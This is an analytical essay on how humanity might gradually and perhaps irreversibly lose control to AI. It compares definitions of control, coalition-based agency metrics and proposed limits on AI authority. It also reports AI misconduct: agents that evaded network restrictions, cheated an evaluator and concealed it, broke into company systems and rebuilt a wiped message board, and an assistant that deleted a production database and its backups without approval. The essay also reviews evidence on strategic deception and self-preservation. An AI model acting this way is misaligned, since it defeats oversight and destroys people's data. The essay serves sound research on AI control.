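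Fourth, institutions already reward some results that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Competition also pushes institutions to hand over decisions, because a company whose managers read every contract may lose customers to one whose software signs in seconds.

The fifth step is that losses in one area spread to others. Whoever controls the economy can pay for political campaigns and for the films people watch, and a public that has grown used to AI decisions may vote for more of them. In the sixth, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and in the extreme case they cannot feed themselves, even though none of these steps requires a hostile machine or a foolish decision.

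### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss, relative and absolute disempowerment. In a case of relative disempowerment, people might at first direct all of an economy that produces 100 a year. Later it produces 1,000, of which people direct 150 and AI-run companies reinvest the other 850 as their software determines. People are 50% richer than before, but their share of economic decisions has fallen from 100% to 15%. Under absolute disempowerment, people would also become poorer, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents this version as a flowchart in which AI spreads, people lose their paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive.

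The two degrees of loss create different obstacles to reversal. People who are comfortable but unimportant may be able to change things but have little motive to do so, while people who are starving would have an overwhelming motive but might have nothing left to bargain with.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss could be "effectively irreversible", but they do not define the phrase. They give no deadline or cost for reversal and do not specify who would be unable to carry it out. They also leave open the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. The most natural reading is that people would have lost the money, votes and bargaining power they would need to recover their influence. On that reading, recovery would be possible in principle, but nobody would be able to bring it about. This is a claim about reversal capacity. A restoration test could check it for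 a single office, but nobody has yet described an equivalent test for humanity as a whole.

### What people mean by losing control

Researchers use "loss of control" for several kinds of event. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments support, separates passive from active loss (described in Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). Gradual disempowerment is mostly passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions because they trust AI systems or fear falling behind, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss, AI systems evade or resist oversight.

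Stix and colleagues instead sort cases by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt), a scheme Uuk and colleagues also describe. A deviation is low on both scales. Bounded loss of control is severe but easy to interrupt, and strict loss of control is severe and hard to interrupt. Robodebt would probably count as bounded, because it harmed hundreds of thousands of people but the government stopped it within days of deciding to.

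Most writers on the subject never explain what control is, according to Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and change them later.
- They need a working loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
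- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The parts of their organisation must pursue compatible goals.

On this definition, control always belongs to a particular party and applies at a particular level. The director of the benefits office may have lost control of individual rulings while Parliament still controls how much it spends on disability. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if a system merely disrupts their plans. Chin and colleagues point out that losses of this kind have long existed.

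*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a more practical standard for control. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the action while doing so can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to act. This standard is close to effective control but adds accountability.

The most demanding definition comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a failure-mode analysis dated October 2026. Under this definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or a temporary handover is not enough.

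Sienicki and Sienicki use separate quantities for people's current influence and their prospects of recovering it. *H* is how much influence people have now, from 0 to 1. *Q* is the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence after some hazardous process, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*. Two countries might both have an *H* of 0.2, but if one has kept its trained officials and its records, its *Q* might be 0.9 while the other's is 0.3. An observer who measured only current influence would miss this difference. There is no agreed way to measure either quantity, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer them only as shorthand.

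The definitions give different verdicts on the benefits office in its fifth year, when 40 caseworkers remain and letters go out unread.

| Definition | Has anyone lost control? |
|---|---|
| Passive loss | Yes, if nobody can realistically oversee the rulings |
| Active loss | No, because the system resists nobody |
| Strict loss | Only if the harm is severe and hard to interrupt |
| Chin and colleagues | The director has, over single rulings; Parliament may not have, over the budget |
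| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Yes, if no named person can stop a wrong refusal in time |
| Permanent disempowerment | No, since Parliament could still pay to rebuild the office |

Whether a headline that "humans have lost control" of the office is true may depend on the definition used. Evidence for one kind of loss is often weak evidence for another, and the most systematic review so far covers only active loss of control.

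### Evidence that AI systems resist control

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 recent experimental studies for evidence of eight properties that might help an AI system escape its developers' control. Three of the authors independently rated the evidence for each property. They asked whether a test measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

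| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal) | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |

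The overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but it remains unclear whether the models pursued a goal or matched patterns in artificial prompts. The two studies of replication gave conflicting evidence. The verdict on situational awareness depended heavily on the scoring and could have been positive under a more generous standard. No study scored high on whether its findings would hold in real use.

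The review covers models released up to mid-2025, and later events have provided a kind of evidence it lacked. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not realise it was important until July. Because these agents reached live systems, critics can no longer dismiss all the evidence as a product of contrived tests. But people did stop the agents, so the incident is evidence for active, not permanent, loss of control.

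The review and the incident reveal little about gradual disempowerment. Uuk and colleagues excluded passive loss and delegated control from their analysis. An office could become just as dependent on a benefits system that never deceives anyone, and a test for deception would not detect that dependence.

### Obedient AI and a few powerful people

An AI system is usually called aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system would not prevent gradual disempowerment. Even if every company had perfectly obedient software, competition could still push them all towards results that none of their owners wanted.

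The AI researcher Tom Davidson doubts the gradual disempowerment argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. He finds it convincing only if the AI systems are misaligned or if power ends up with a small group of people. If alignment succeeds, a president or the head of an AI company could ask a truthful assistant whether current policy was leading to disaster, and change course. Davidson can imagine all humans losing power even then, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

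Participants in an online discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* were similarly divided. One said current technical plans are necessary but insufficient, because nobody knows what to do even if they succeed. Another disagreed and pointed to corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system lets people correct it.

Specifying who would lose control resolves part of this dispute. Suppose 50 officials and executives could still order every AI system in a country to stop, but 60 million citizens could not make them do it. Humanity would not have lost control, because some humans would still have it. But for the citizens the change might be irreversible, even if the constitution gave them formal authority. If Davidson's objection is right, it shows that the word "humanity" in the claim is too broad, but it offers most people little reassurance.

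He also asks whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might achieve what they want more reliably than they could. The definition of control from Chin and colleagues partly supports him, because it requires reliable achievement of one's goals rather than command over the AI. But it also requires the ability to change goals, so a public that gets excellent results from a system it could not redirect has only half of what the definition requires.

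### Does power depend on work?

People who do no paid work can be politically powerful. American pensioners, for example, defend Social Security, and politicians take a risk if they try to cut it.

Pensioners are an imperfect test, however. They live among workers who pay taxes, staff the army and expect to retire one day, so the government still depends on the people most likely to take the pensioners' side. Oil states come closer to the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear, but even there the government needs human soldiers and officials. Many oil states also have different histories from other countries, and some were undemocratic before anyone found oil. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. At most, these examples suggest that losing economic leverage is dangerous where other protections are weak.

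Davidson objects on economic grounds that people could live on capital. Wages would end, but somebody would own the machines, and if AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. In the economy that produces 1,000, a 50% tax on the 850 under AI direction would raise 425. People would then direct 575, more than half of the total.

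The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes a government that still wants to collect the tax and give the money to people. In the political part of their argument, Kulveit and colleagues raise the question of whether such a government would survive, and the economic objection alone cannot settle that. Capital ownership is also very unequal, and Davidson accepts that his scenario points towards a strong concentration of wealth.

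In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied with two historical examples of groups that owned nearly everything at the start but did not stay in charge. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. Kings once had absolute power but became figureheads.

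These cases show that owners can lose relative power without anyone confiscating their property, but not that they can lose it to software. The aristocracy and the kings lost power to other people, who had ambitions of their own and could hold property and office. Another of the paper's authors, replying to a reader with objections like Davidson's, agreed with much of what the reader said. But he thought the most important safeguard was that AI systems have no strong rights of their own, and he expected this safeguard to weaken first. If he is right, laws on whether AI systems can own property matter more than their present effects suggest. Davidson sees no competitive reason to grant such rights, since an owner can let an AI system make as much money as possible without letting it keep any.

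### Can competitors turn back together?

A company that stops delegating may lose business to rivals that continue. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues believe them and conclude that companies, investors and countries are arranged so that nobody can say no.

Davidson expects coordination to be fairly easy because few actors are involved and they deal with one another repeatedly. Game theory shows when he could be right. Suppose two countries would each gain 3 a year if both limited delegation and 1 a year if neither did. A country that breaks the agreement gains 5 that year while the other gets nothing, and after that neither limits delegation. If the contest has an 80% chance each year of continuing to the next, keeping the agreement is worth 15 on average and breaking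 it is worth 9. If the chance is only 30%, keeping it is worth about 4.3 and breaking it about 5.4. Keeping the agreement is worth more only when the chance is above 50%.

Repeated dealings therefore help only if nobody expects one year's lead to decide the contest and each side can see what the other is doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues give an encouraging example from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But checking whether a minister still reads her briefings is harder than counting missiles.

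Rosenbacke and colleagues also examined fifty older safety mechanisms, including referees and the automatic halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This weakens the idea that reversal needs everyone to agree first. However, it doesn't show how often such first steps succeed, because the sample includes only mechanisms that survived and leaves out rules that rivals ignored and everyone forgot.

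Competition is also much weaker in some institutions than in others. A benefits office has no rivals, and a court that goes back to human judges does not lose its cases to a faster court. Governments may still delegate to save money or to keep up with military rivals. The argument about competition fits companies and armies best, and it does little to explain why a benefits office could not go back to human decisions.

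### Strong feedback and permanent loss

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks their account of a society sliding towards catastrophe leaves out conflict, protest and organised resistance, and that society could take a different path or reverse course. The end of Robodebt fits his account, though a system with fewer visible errors might provoke far less resistance. Jedlička shows that the argument omits these forces, but not that they would be strong enough to stop the slide.

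Even strong feedback can fade. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence in the economy, which makes them lose 5 in politics, then 2.5 in culture, and so on. Each loss is half the one before, so the total approaches 20 points. In general, a first loss of 10 grows to 10/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the size of each loss relative to the one before. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 100, which might be all the influence people had.

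The same multiplier can work in the other direction. If *r* is 0.5 and voters win back 10 points of political influence, they may pass laws that give workers or consumers another 5, which lead to further gains, for a total of 20. Jedlička uses bank runs to illustrate how beliefs can come true because people act on them. A bank run has extremely strong feedback, yet a government can often end one by guaranteeing deposits. Feedback makes a loss of influence hard to reverse only if influence is easier to lose than to regain.

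*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) builds such an asymmetry into a simulation. The simulated institutions neglect long-term problems, lose the experts who understood them, and fall below a threshold of human capacity. They reach this "irreversibility threshold" within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard remedies. Sahoo grants that an institution below the threshold could rebuild its expertise, but assumes that a rational one would not pay to do so. The result therefore depends on assumptions about motive and cost, and is not a forecast based on observed institutions.

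A smaller made-up model shows how much such assumptions matter. An office has a skill score out of 100 and loses 10% of its skill each year. Above 40, experienced staff train newcomers well enough to add 15%, so skill grows by 5% a year. Below 40, there are too few teachers and training adds only 5%, so skill shrinks by 5% a year. An office at 30 cannot recover on its own, but if it borrows trainers who add 5 points a year, its score rises to 33.5, then 36.8, then almost 40. In the fourth year it passes 40 and can continue recovering without help.

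The office in this example can recover because someone outside it still has the skill. A country could likewise borrow judges or engineers from its neighbours. Humanity has no outside source of skilled people, so a threshold that is harmless for one country to cross might be dangerous if every country crossed it at about the same time. Governments therefore have a reason to avoid all delegating the same work at once, even if each could safely do so alone.

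Davidson argues that a gradual process leaves time to understand the danger and respond. This is true as long as the ability to respond declines more slowly than understanding grows. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that institutions have learned to manage the hazards of aviation and nuclear power, but may improve and still fall behind.

### Statements that observations could refute

The claim that humanity could permanently lose control combines several statements, and some are much easier to test than others.

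| Statement | What would count against it | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People lose influence over institutions that need their work less | Policy follows public opinion just as closely after AI replaces much of the workforce | Now, in part |
| 2. Organisations that delegate more displace those that delegate less | Companies that keep people in charge hold their market share | Now |
| 3. Losses in one area cause losses in others | Workers who lose bargaining power gain political influence by organising | Now, over several years |
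| 4. Resistance is too weak to reverse delegation | Most serious attempts to take decisions back succeed on time and within budget | Now, for single institutions |
| 5. Named people cannot restore control by a set date and at a set cost | They do so, or a realistic trial shows that they could | Now for an office; for a country, mostly after the fact |
| 6. Nobody will ever restore it | Somebody restores it | Only after the fact |

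The first statement is hard to test because a government that already ignores its citizens may be quicker to replace its officials with AI systems. A researcher would need to compare places that adopted similar systems at different times for reasons unrelated to politics, such as when an old software contract expired. The statement would gain support if public opinion had less effect on policy in the early adopters than in later ones, and if this difference appeared only after adoption. An earlier difference would suggest that weak democracy leads to delegation.

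Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political measurements. The economic ones include AI's share of national output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the amount it spends without supervision. The cultural ones include how much popular content AI produces and how deep people's relationships with AI become. The political ones include the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them; the role of AI in courts, policy and security; and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes.

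Most of these numbers measure how much AI does. They would rise if people lost influence, but also if people used AI heavily and kept the power to overrule it. The last political measure comes closer to showing whether people keep that power. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed metrics for who can settle a decision, and override rates show how often reviewers change a system's recommendations.

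Studies of individual users have the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, counts deference to AI as disempowering only if it distorts a person's view of reality or leads her to judgements or actions that are not really her own. It describes the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear as more permanent, structural and pervasive. But it suggests a link between the two, because people working with AI may produce work that fits human values less well and still win business by being more efficient. That would be evidence for the second statement, and researchers could look for it today by comparing the output of people working with AI and people working without it.

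A single recovery would refute the sixth statement, but no number of years without one could prove it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against inferring permanence from a failure to recover by some arbitrary date, and say that anyone who claims permanent loss must explain why no realistic way to recover remains. Governments can't wait for the evidence either, because if the statement were true, they could no longer act on it.

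Statements with deadlines are more useful. A researcher might predict that no country in which AI has decided at least 80% of benefit claims for ten years will return half of those decisions to people within five years of its legislature voting to do so. A single country that did so would disprove the prediction.

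## RAND's model of who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose counting the groups that can settle a decision and tracking how many people those groups contain, whereas Kulveit and colleagues mostly propose measuring how much work AI does. Moon, a mathematician, and Boudreaux, a policy researcher, both work at RAND. Their model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions together. They want to measure the loss of "collective human agency". According to *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary in the conservative Christian outlet The Washington Stand, this means humanity's capacity to make consequential choices about shared resources, institutions and the social environment.

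### Groups that can settle a matter

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. It is minimal if it needs every one of its members. On a five-person board that needs three votes to pass a motion, any group of three, four or five members is decisive, which makes 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 decisive coalitions. Only the 10 groups of three are minimal, because a larger group could lose a member and still pass the motion.

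Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions shows which groups can settle which choices. The size of the minimal coalitions shows how many members have to agree, and their composition shows how many of those members are people. Because these metrics apply to many kinds of decision-making, a researcher could use them to compare a city council with a company board.

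The model has three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, such as a vote. In agenda control, AI systems affect which options reach the people who decide.

A researcher needs more than one of the metrics to detect even the first two pathways. Suppose two of the five board members leave because software now does their work, and the other three need two votes to decide. The number of decisive coalitions falls from 16 to 4 and the size of a minimal coalition falls from three to two, but every coalition is still all human. If AI systems take the two empty seats instead, the number stays at 16 and the minimal size at three, and only the composition changes.

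### A board with AI members

A hypothetical example, not from RAND's report, shows how the makeup of the minimal coalitions changes as AI systems take more of the board's five seats. The board always needs three votes to decide, so the number of these coalitions stays at 10.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions | Average number of people in a coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
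| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |

With one AI seat, people can still pass a decision without the AI system's support if three of the four agree. With two, all three people have to agree. With three, people can no longer pass anything by themselves, while the AI systems can pass any decision without human votes.

Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics can detect when the loss of agency speeds up. In this example, whether it speeds up depends on how the loss is measured. The number of all-human coalitions falls by 6, then 3, then 1, so the loss seems to slow down. As a share of the remaining coalitions, it falls by 60%, then 75%, then 100%, so the loss seems to speed up. The average number of people in a coalition falls by a steady 0.6 each time. A monitoring body would have to choose its measure before looking at the trend, or it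 could pick whichever one supported its case.

### Two copies of the same system

An AI system can have more power than its number of seats suggests. The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. An analyst lists every winning group and checks which members are essential, meaning the group would lose without them. A member's normalised index is their share of all the cases in which someone is essential. On a board of five independent members that decides by majority vote, each member is essential in six of the 30 cases and so has 20% of the voting power.

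If two seats belong to copies of one AI system that always agree, they act as a single voter with a weight of 2, alongside three people with one vote each.

| Winning group | How many such groups | Is the AI pair essential? | Is each person in the group essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pair and one person | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| AI pair and two people | 3 | Yes | No |
| AI pair and three people | 1 | No | No |
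| Three people | 1 | Not in the group | Yes |

The AI pair is essential in 6 groups and each of the three people is essential in 2, for a total of 12 cases. The pair therefore has half of the voting power with 40% of the seats. Each person's share of the voting power falls from 20% to about 17%.

The copies also change the list of minimal coalitions. An analyst who didn't know that the two systems always agree would list 10. Because they do, there are only 4 in practice: the two systems with any one of the three people, or all three people together. If a third copy replaced one of the people, the AI systems would have all the voting power, even though two people would still be on the board.

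The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but real boards rarely vote that way. If the three people always voted together, they would win every vote and the AI pair's share would fall to zero. The two copies might also disagree if they received different instructions or information. The 50% figure therefore depends on the assumption that the copies vote together and the people don't.

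Copies of one AI system have a larger effect when they hold seats on many boards. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models from a few companies may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. Suppose 1,000 boards each give two seats to copies of one model, which vote the same way, and the three people on each board vote independently and at random. The people would all agree in a quarter of cases and the copies would decide the rest, so one model would determine the result on about 750 boards, even though each board could truthfully report that most of its members were human.

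### Choosing the options

Agenda control also includes power over the order in which people vote, and this can determine the result even if no option is missing. Suppose a board of five people has to set a policy for disability claims with unclear medical evidence. It can approve such claims, order a second examination or refuse them. The members disagree as follows:

- Two members prefer approval, then examination, then refusal.
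- Two members prefer examination, then refusal, then approval.
- One member prefers refusal, then approval, then examination.

Approval beats examination by 3 votes to 2, examination beats refusal by 4 to 1, and refusal beats approval by 3 to 2. Each policy loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

| First vote | Winner | Its opponent in the second vote | Final policy |
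|---|---|---|---|
| Examination or refusal | Examination | Approval | Approval |
| Approval or refusal | Refusal | Examination | Examination |
| Approval or examination | Approval | Refusal | Refusal |

If the members voted strategically, some orders would produce a different winner, but each policy would still win under one of the orders. An AI system that only drew up the timetable for the meeting could therefore get any of the three policies adopted.

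An AI system can influence any board's decision by leaving out options, even if the members don't disagree in this circular way. Suppose it considers 12 policies and gives the board a shortlist of three. If it drops the policy that all five members would have liked best, they can't vote for it.

Agenda control leaves all the counts from the board example unchanged. There are still 16 decisive coalitions and 10 minimal ones, each minimal one consisting of three people and no AI system, and each person's normalised Banzhaf index is still 20%. Moon and Boudreaux treat agenda control as a separate pathway. They want researchers to measure when AI systems shape the alternatives that people see, which can't be done from a list of decisive coalitions.

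An analyst could adapt the counts by asking which groups can get each feasible policy adopted, including policies left off the shortlist. If nobody on the board can restore a missing policy, no coalition is decisive for it. But the analyst would have to know which policies were missing. To find out, some board members could write their own lists for a sample of decisions before seeing the system's. Letting any member add an option would also weaken agenda control, provided that members had the time and knowledge to think of one.

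In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026), the business scholar Michael Santoro argues that human reviewers in government often get involved only at the end of a process, after software has shaped what they review. One of his examples is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a machine-learning system produces risk scores to support child welfare screening. A score alone does not remove any family from consideration, so this is agenda control only if staff use the scores to decide which cases to examine.

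AI systems can also influence people who have every option available to them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of several choices between two defensible options, a coin toss determined which one the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge. On the four analytical choices, participants followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

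When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the participants repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. The participants may have found the arguments persuasive, and following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible. The agent also did not hide the alternative, so its influence was persuasion rather than agenda control. But a coalition count would show only that a person had made every decision.

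### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux's model has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They treat this state as the point of irreversibility and suggest that researchers could monitor how far a society is from it.

The words "for all choices" matter because people can lose control of some decisions and keep control of others. If three AI systems control a company's board but the shareholders can dismiss them, people still have a decisive coalition over who sits on the board. They could lose every vote about prices and products and still take the seats back. If the AI systems also controlled appointments and the rules for changing them, no such coalition of people would remain.

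In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons people might not be able to undo the end state. The AI systems would be in control and would have to choose to give power back. People would depend on AI and might no longer have the skills to take over. AI systems would also be part of so many decision-making structures that removing them would be costly and complex.

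Only the first of these reasons follows from the coalitions themselves. The other two concern reversal capacity, and they could make a change irreversible long before the end state. For example, the director of the benefits office in its fifth year can still order a return to human decisions but lacks the staff to carry it out. A society could look far from the end state while most of its offices were already in this condition.

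Moon and Boudreaux are more cautious than The Washington Stand, which calls permanent erosion RAND's "most sobering finding". They attribute to "several theories" the idea that people may be unable to recover beyond a threshold, and offer metrics to identify where that threshold might be. The model's mathematical end state shows what complete loss would look like, but it is not evidence that any country is approaching such a loss.

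### What the counts leave out

A single minimal coalition could also consist of one human dictator. The definition of the end state does not mention AI, so a researcher needs the composition metric to tell rule by AI from rule by a human dictator. The definition also fits some harmless arrangements. If five people can act only when they all agree, the whole group is the only decisive coalition and therefore the single minimal coalition for every choice they face, but those five people have not lost their agency.

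The counts also depend on knowing who decides in practice. Before the AI system arrived, the director of the benefits office had the legal power to grant or refuse any claim, so on paper she was already a minimal coalition of one. She still has that power in the fifth year, so a count based on the law would show no change.

A researcher could instead count everyone whose cooperation the director needs to refuse two thirds of all claims. That might be 300 of the 400 caseworkers in the first year, but only the supplier in the fifth. The change is large, but the figure of 300 is a judgement. Another researcher might reasonably say 100, reasoning that a few hundred unhappy caseworkers would still follow orders. The mathematics is exact once the coalitions are known, but finding them takes interviews, records and some guesswork.

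The model seems best suited to bodies that vote under known rules, such as boards, panels of judges and legislatures. It is harder to apply to a hierarchy, where one person has formal authority but hundreds of others affect what happens.

Even a perfect count of all-human minimal coalitions would not show whether people could resume the work. Two boards might each have five human members and 10 such coalitions, but one oversees an office with 400 trained caseworkers and the other an office with none. If both boards voted to stop using AI, only the first board's vote would have much effect. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that formal authority could persist after people had lost both effective influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Moon and Boudreaux recognise this problem and recommend that organisations separately assess whether they could restore human decision-making, including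 by maintaining expertise and institutional knowledge.

### Minimum human participation and agency audits

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider a minimum level of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas, such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. On the five-seat board, requiring at least one person in every minimal coalition would allow two AI seats, while requiring at least two people would allow only one AI seat.

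The weaker rule provides little protection if the AI systems are copies, because the pair needs only one person to agree with it. The board could solve this without removing an AI seat by requiring three votes to pass a motion, including votes from at least two of the three people. There would then be seven minimal coalitions: one with all three people, and six with two people and one AI system. The AI pair and one person could not pass a motion without a second person. But the people might still agree to whatever the AI systems proposed, so even this rule guarantees only that they have to be asked.

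The minimum would also need to apply to any vote to change it. Otherwise, two AI systems and one human board member could remove the protection by an ordinary vote.

RAND's researchers are developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux points out that developers already have their models assessed for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but nobody has had a way to assess their effect on human agency. He suggests treating falling override rates, less time for people to decide, and AI systems that handle many tasks instead of one as warning signs. RAND does not appear to have published the results of an audit yet, so it is still unknown whether the metrics work outside RAND's model.

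Researchers auditing a model before its release could test how strongly it steers people towards an option, much as Herdağdelen and colleagues did, or whether it omits options that experts consider important. They could not learn how many votes it would have, because the institutions that use it decide that later. The same model might advise one board and hold three seats on another. An audit of human agency therefore has to include the institution, and auditors would have to repeat it when the institution changed its rules or dismissed its staff.

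### Keeping AI away from decisions that are costly to reverse

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, would limit AI according to the kind of decision, whatever the number of people involved. They think it is unrealistic to prove that an AI system will always be correct, so institutions should make sure that it can't cause irreversible harm on its own. They propose three boundaries:

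- AI systems have no authority over decisions with a large expected cost of reversal.
- AI systems do not directly control critical resources, such as weapons, energy controls, large computing clusters or capital accounts.
- AI systems cannot increase their own abilities or permissions beyond a small limit without outside approval.

On the five-seat board, two AI systems might be allowed to vote on a contract for office furniture but not on whether to close the office. Such a rule would be more precise than a single minimum for every vote. It also fits the economic theory of option value, which says an institution has more reason to wait when a mistake would be hard to undo.

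Shu and Wei's examples of irreversible decisions include the use of force, the shutdown of critical infrastructure and binding adjudication (rulings that the parties must obey). They count physical, strategic, legal, financial and political costs, but do not set a threshold or specify who would have to bear the costs. Correcting a wrongly refused disability claim might be cheap for the office but expensive for a claimant who has already lost her home.

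It is also sometimes hard to predict how difficult a reversal will be. The Washington Stand reports that an AI assistant deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with every backup, in nine seconds and without asking for approval. The loss seemed final, but the database was eventually restored. A rule requiring human approval for deletions would still have been sensible, because nobody could have counted on that recovery.

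Shu and Wei identify who is in charge by comparing the "control mass" of each person, institution and AI system. Control mass is the rate at which an actor makes decisions, multiplied by the decisions' average impact, how widely they apply, and the share that take effect without any substantive outside check. The actor with the highest control mass is the system's real centre of control.

In the third year at the benefits office, the AI system writes all 200,000 decisions a year. If caseworkers properly review 90% of them, and all decisions have the same impact and reach, the system scores 20,000. The 400 caseworkers score 180,000 together, or 450 each. The AI system is in charge if each caseworker counts separately, but the people are in charge if they count as one institution. The answer, like the number of coalitions, depends on a choice that has to be made outside the mathematics.

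### Rare errors in large numbers

Shu and Wei use a formula to show why a low error rate can be misleading. If each of an AI system's *N* actions has a probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such event is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose *p* is 1 in 100,000. A single action then has a 99.999% chance of causing no such loss. The chance that 100,000 actions all cause none is 0.99999 to the power of 100,000, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one irreversible loss is about 63%. With 10,000 actions that probability would be about 10%, and with a million a loss would be almost certain.

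The formula assumes that the actions are independent once the state of the system is known. Copies of one AI system are likely to break this assumption because they share faults. In the extreme case, the system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a fault that makes every action harmful, and otherwise nothing goes wrong. The probability of any loss is then 1 in 100,000 instead of 63%, but a loss would involve all 100,000 actions. The average number of harmful actions is one in both cases. For an institution that could repair one mistake but not 100,000, the shared fault may be the more serious danger, even though the formula would overstate the probability of a loss.

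Shu and Wei also assume that the average risk per action stays above some minimum as the number of actions grows. They think AI will lead institutions to make many more decisions because each one will be cheap. That seems plausible for trading or advertising, but a benefits office gets the same number of claims whether people or software decide them.

The formula also applies to people. If caseworkers caused an irreversible loss in 1 in 10,000 decisions, 100,000 decisions would almost certainly produce at least one, compared with 63% for the AI system. So a high total probability is not by itself a reason to prefer people. An office would need to compare caseworkers and the AI system over the same number of decisions, and consider whether one fault could affect many claimants before anybody noticed.

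### A theorem about boundaries

Shu and Wei's main result is a theorem that a human institution will remain in charge if all three boundaries hold at all times. The theorem is largely circular because its conditions give people sole authority over irreversible decisions and critical resources, and its conclusion is that people keep control of them. It may help designers see which powers to protect, but it does not show that the protection will last.

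Another problem is that the theorem concerns an AI system's total control mass, but the proof establishes human control only over the protected decisions and resources. An AI system with no authority over irreversible decisions could still make ten million ordinary ones a day and have the highest score overall. The three boundaries don't prevent a company from buying it more computing power so that it can make twenty million.

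The third boundary is weaker than the proof requires because it limits only how fast an AI system can expand its own authority. If the limit is one unit a year, the system could gain 50 units in 50 years without breaking the rule. A fixed maximum would prevent this, or the people who approve expansions could consider the total instead of only the latest step.

Shu and Wei explain why institutions may not keep the boundaries. A company saves money each time it removes a human check, while the loss of control is small and falls on nobody in particular. They describe a company automating recommendations first, then low-risk actions, and eventually the handling of exceptions. They acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in particular sectors, and suggest measuring how often people override AI-initiated actions.

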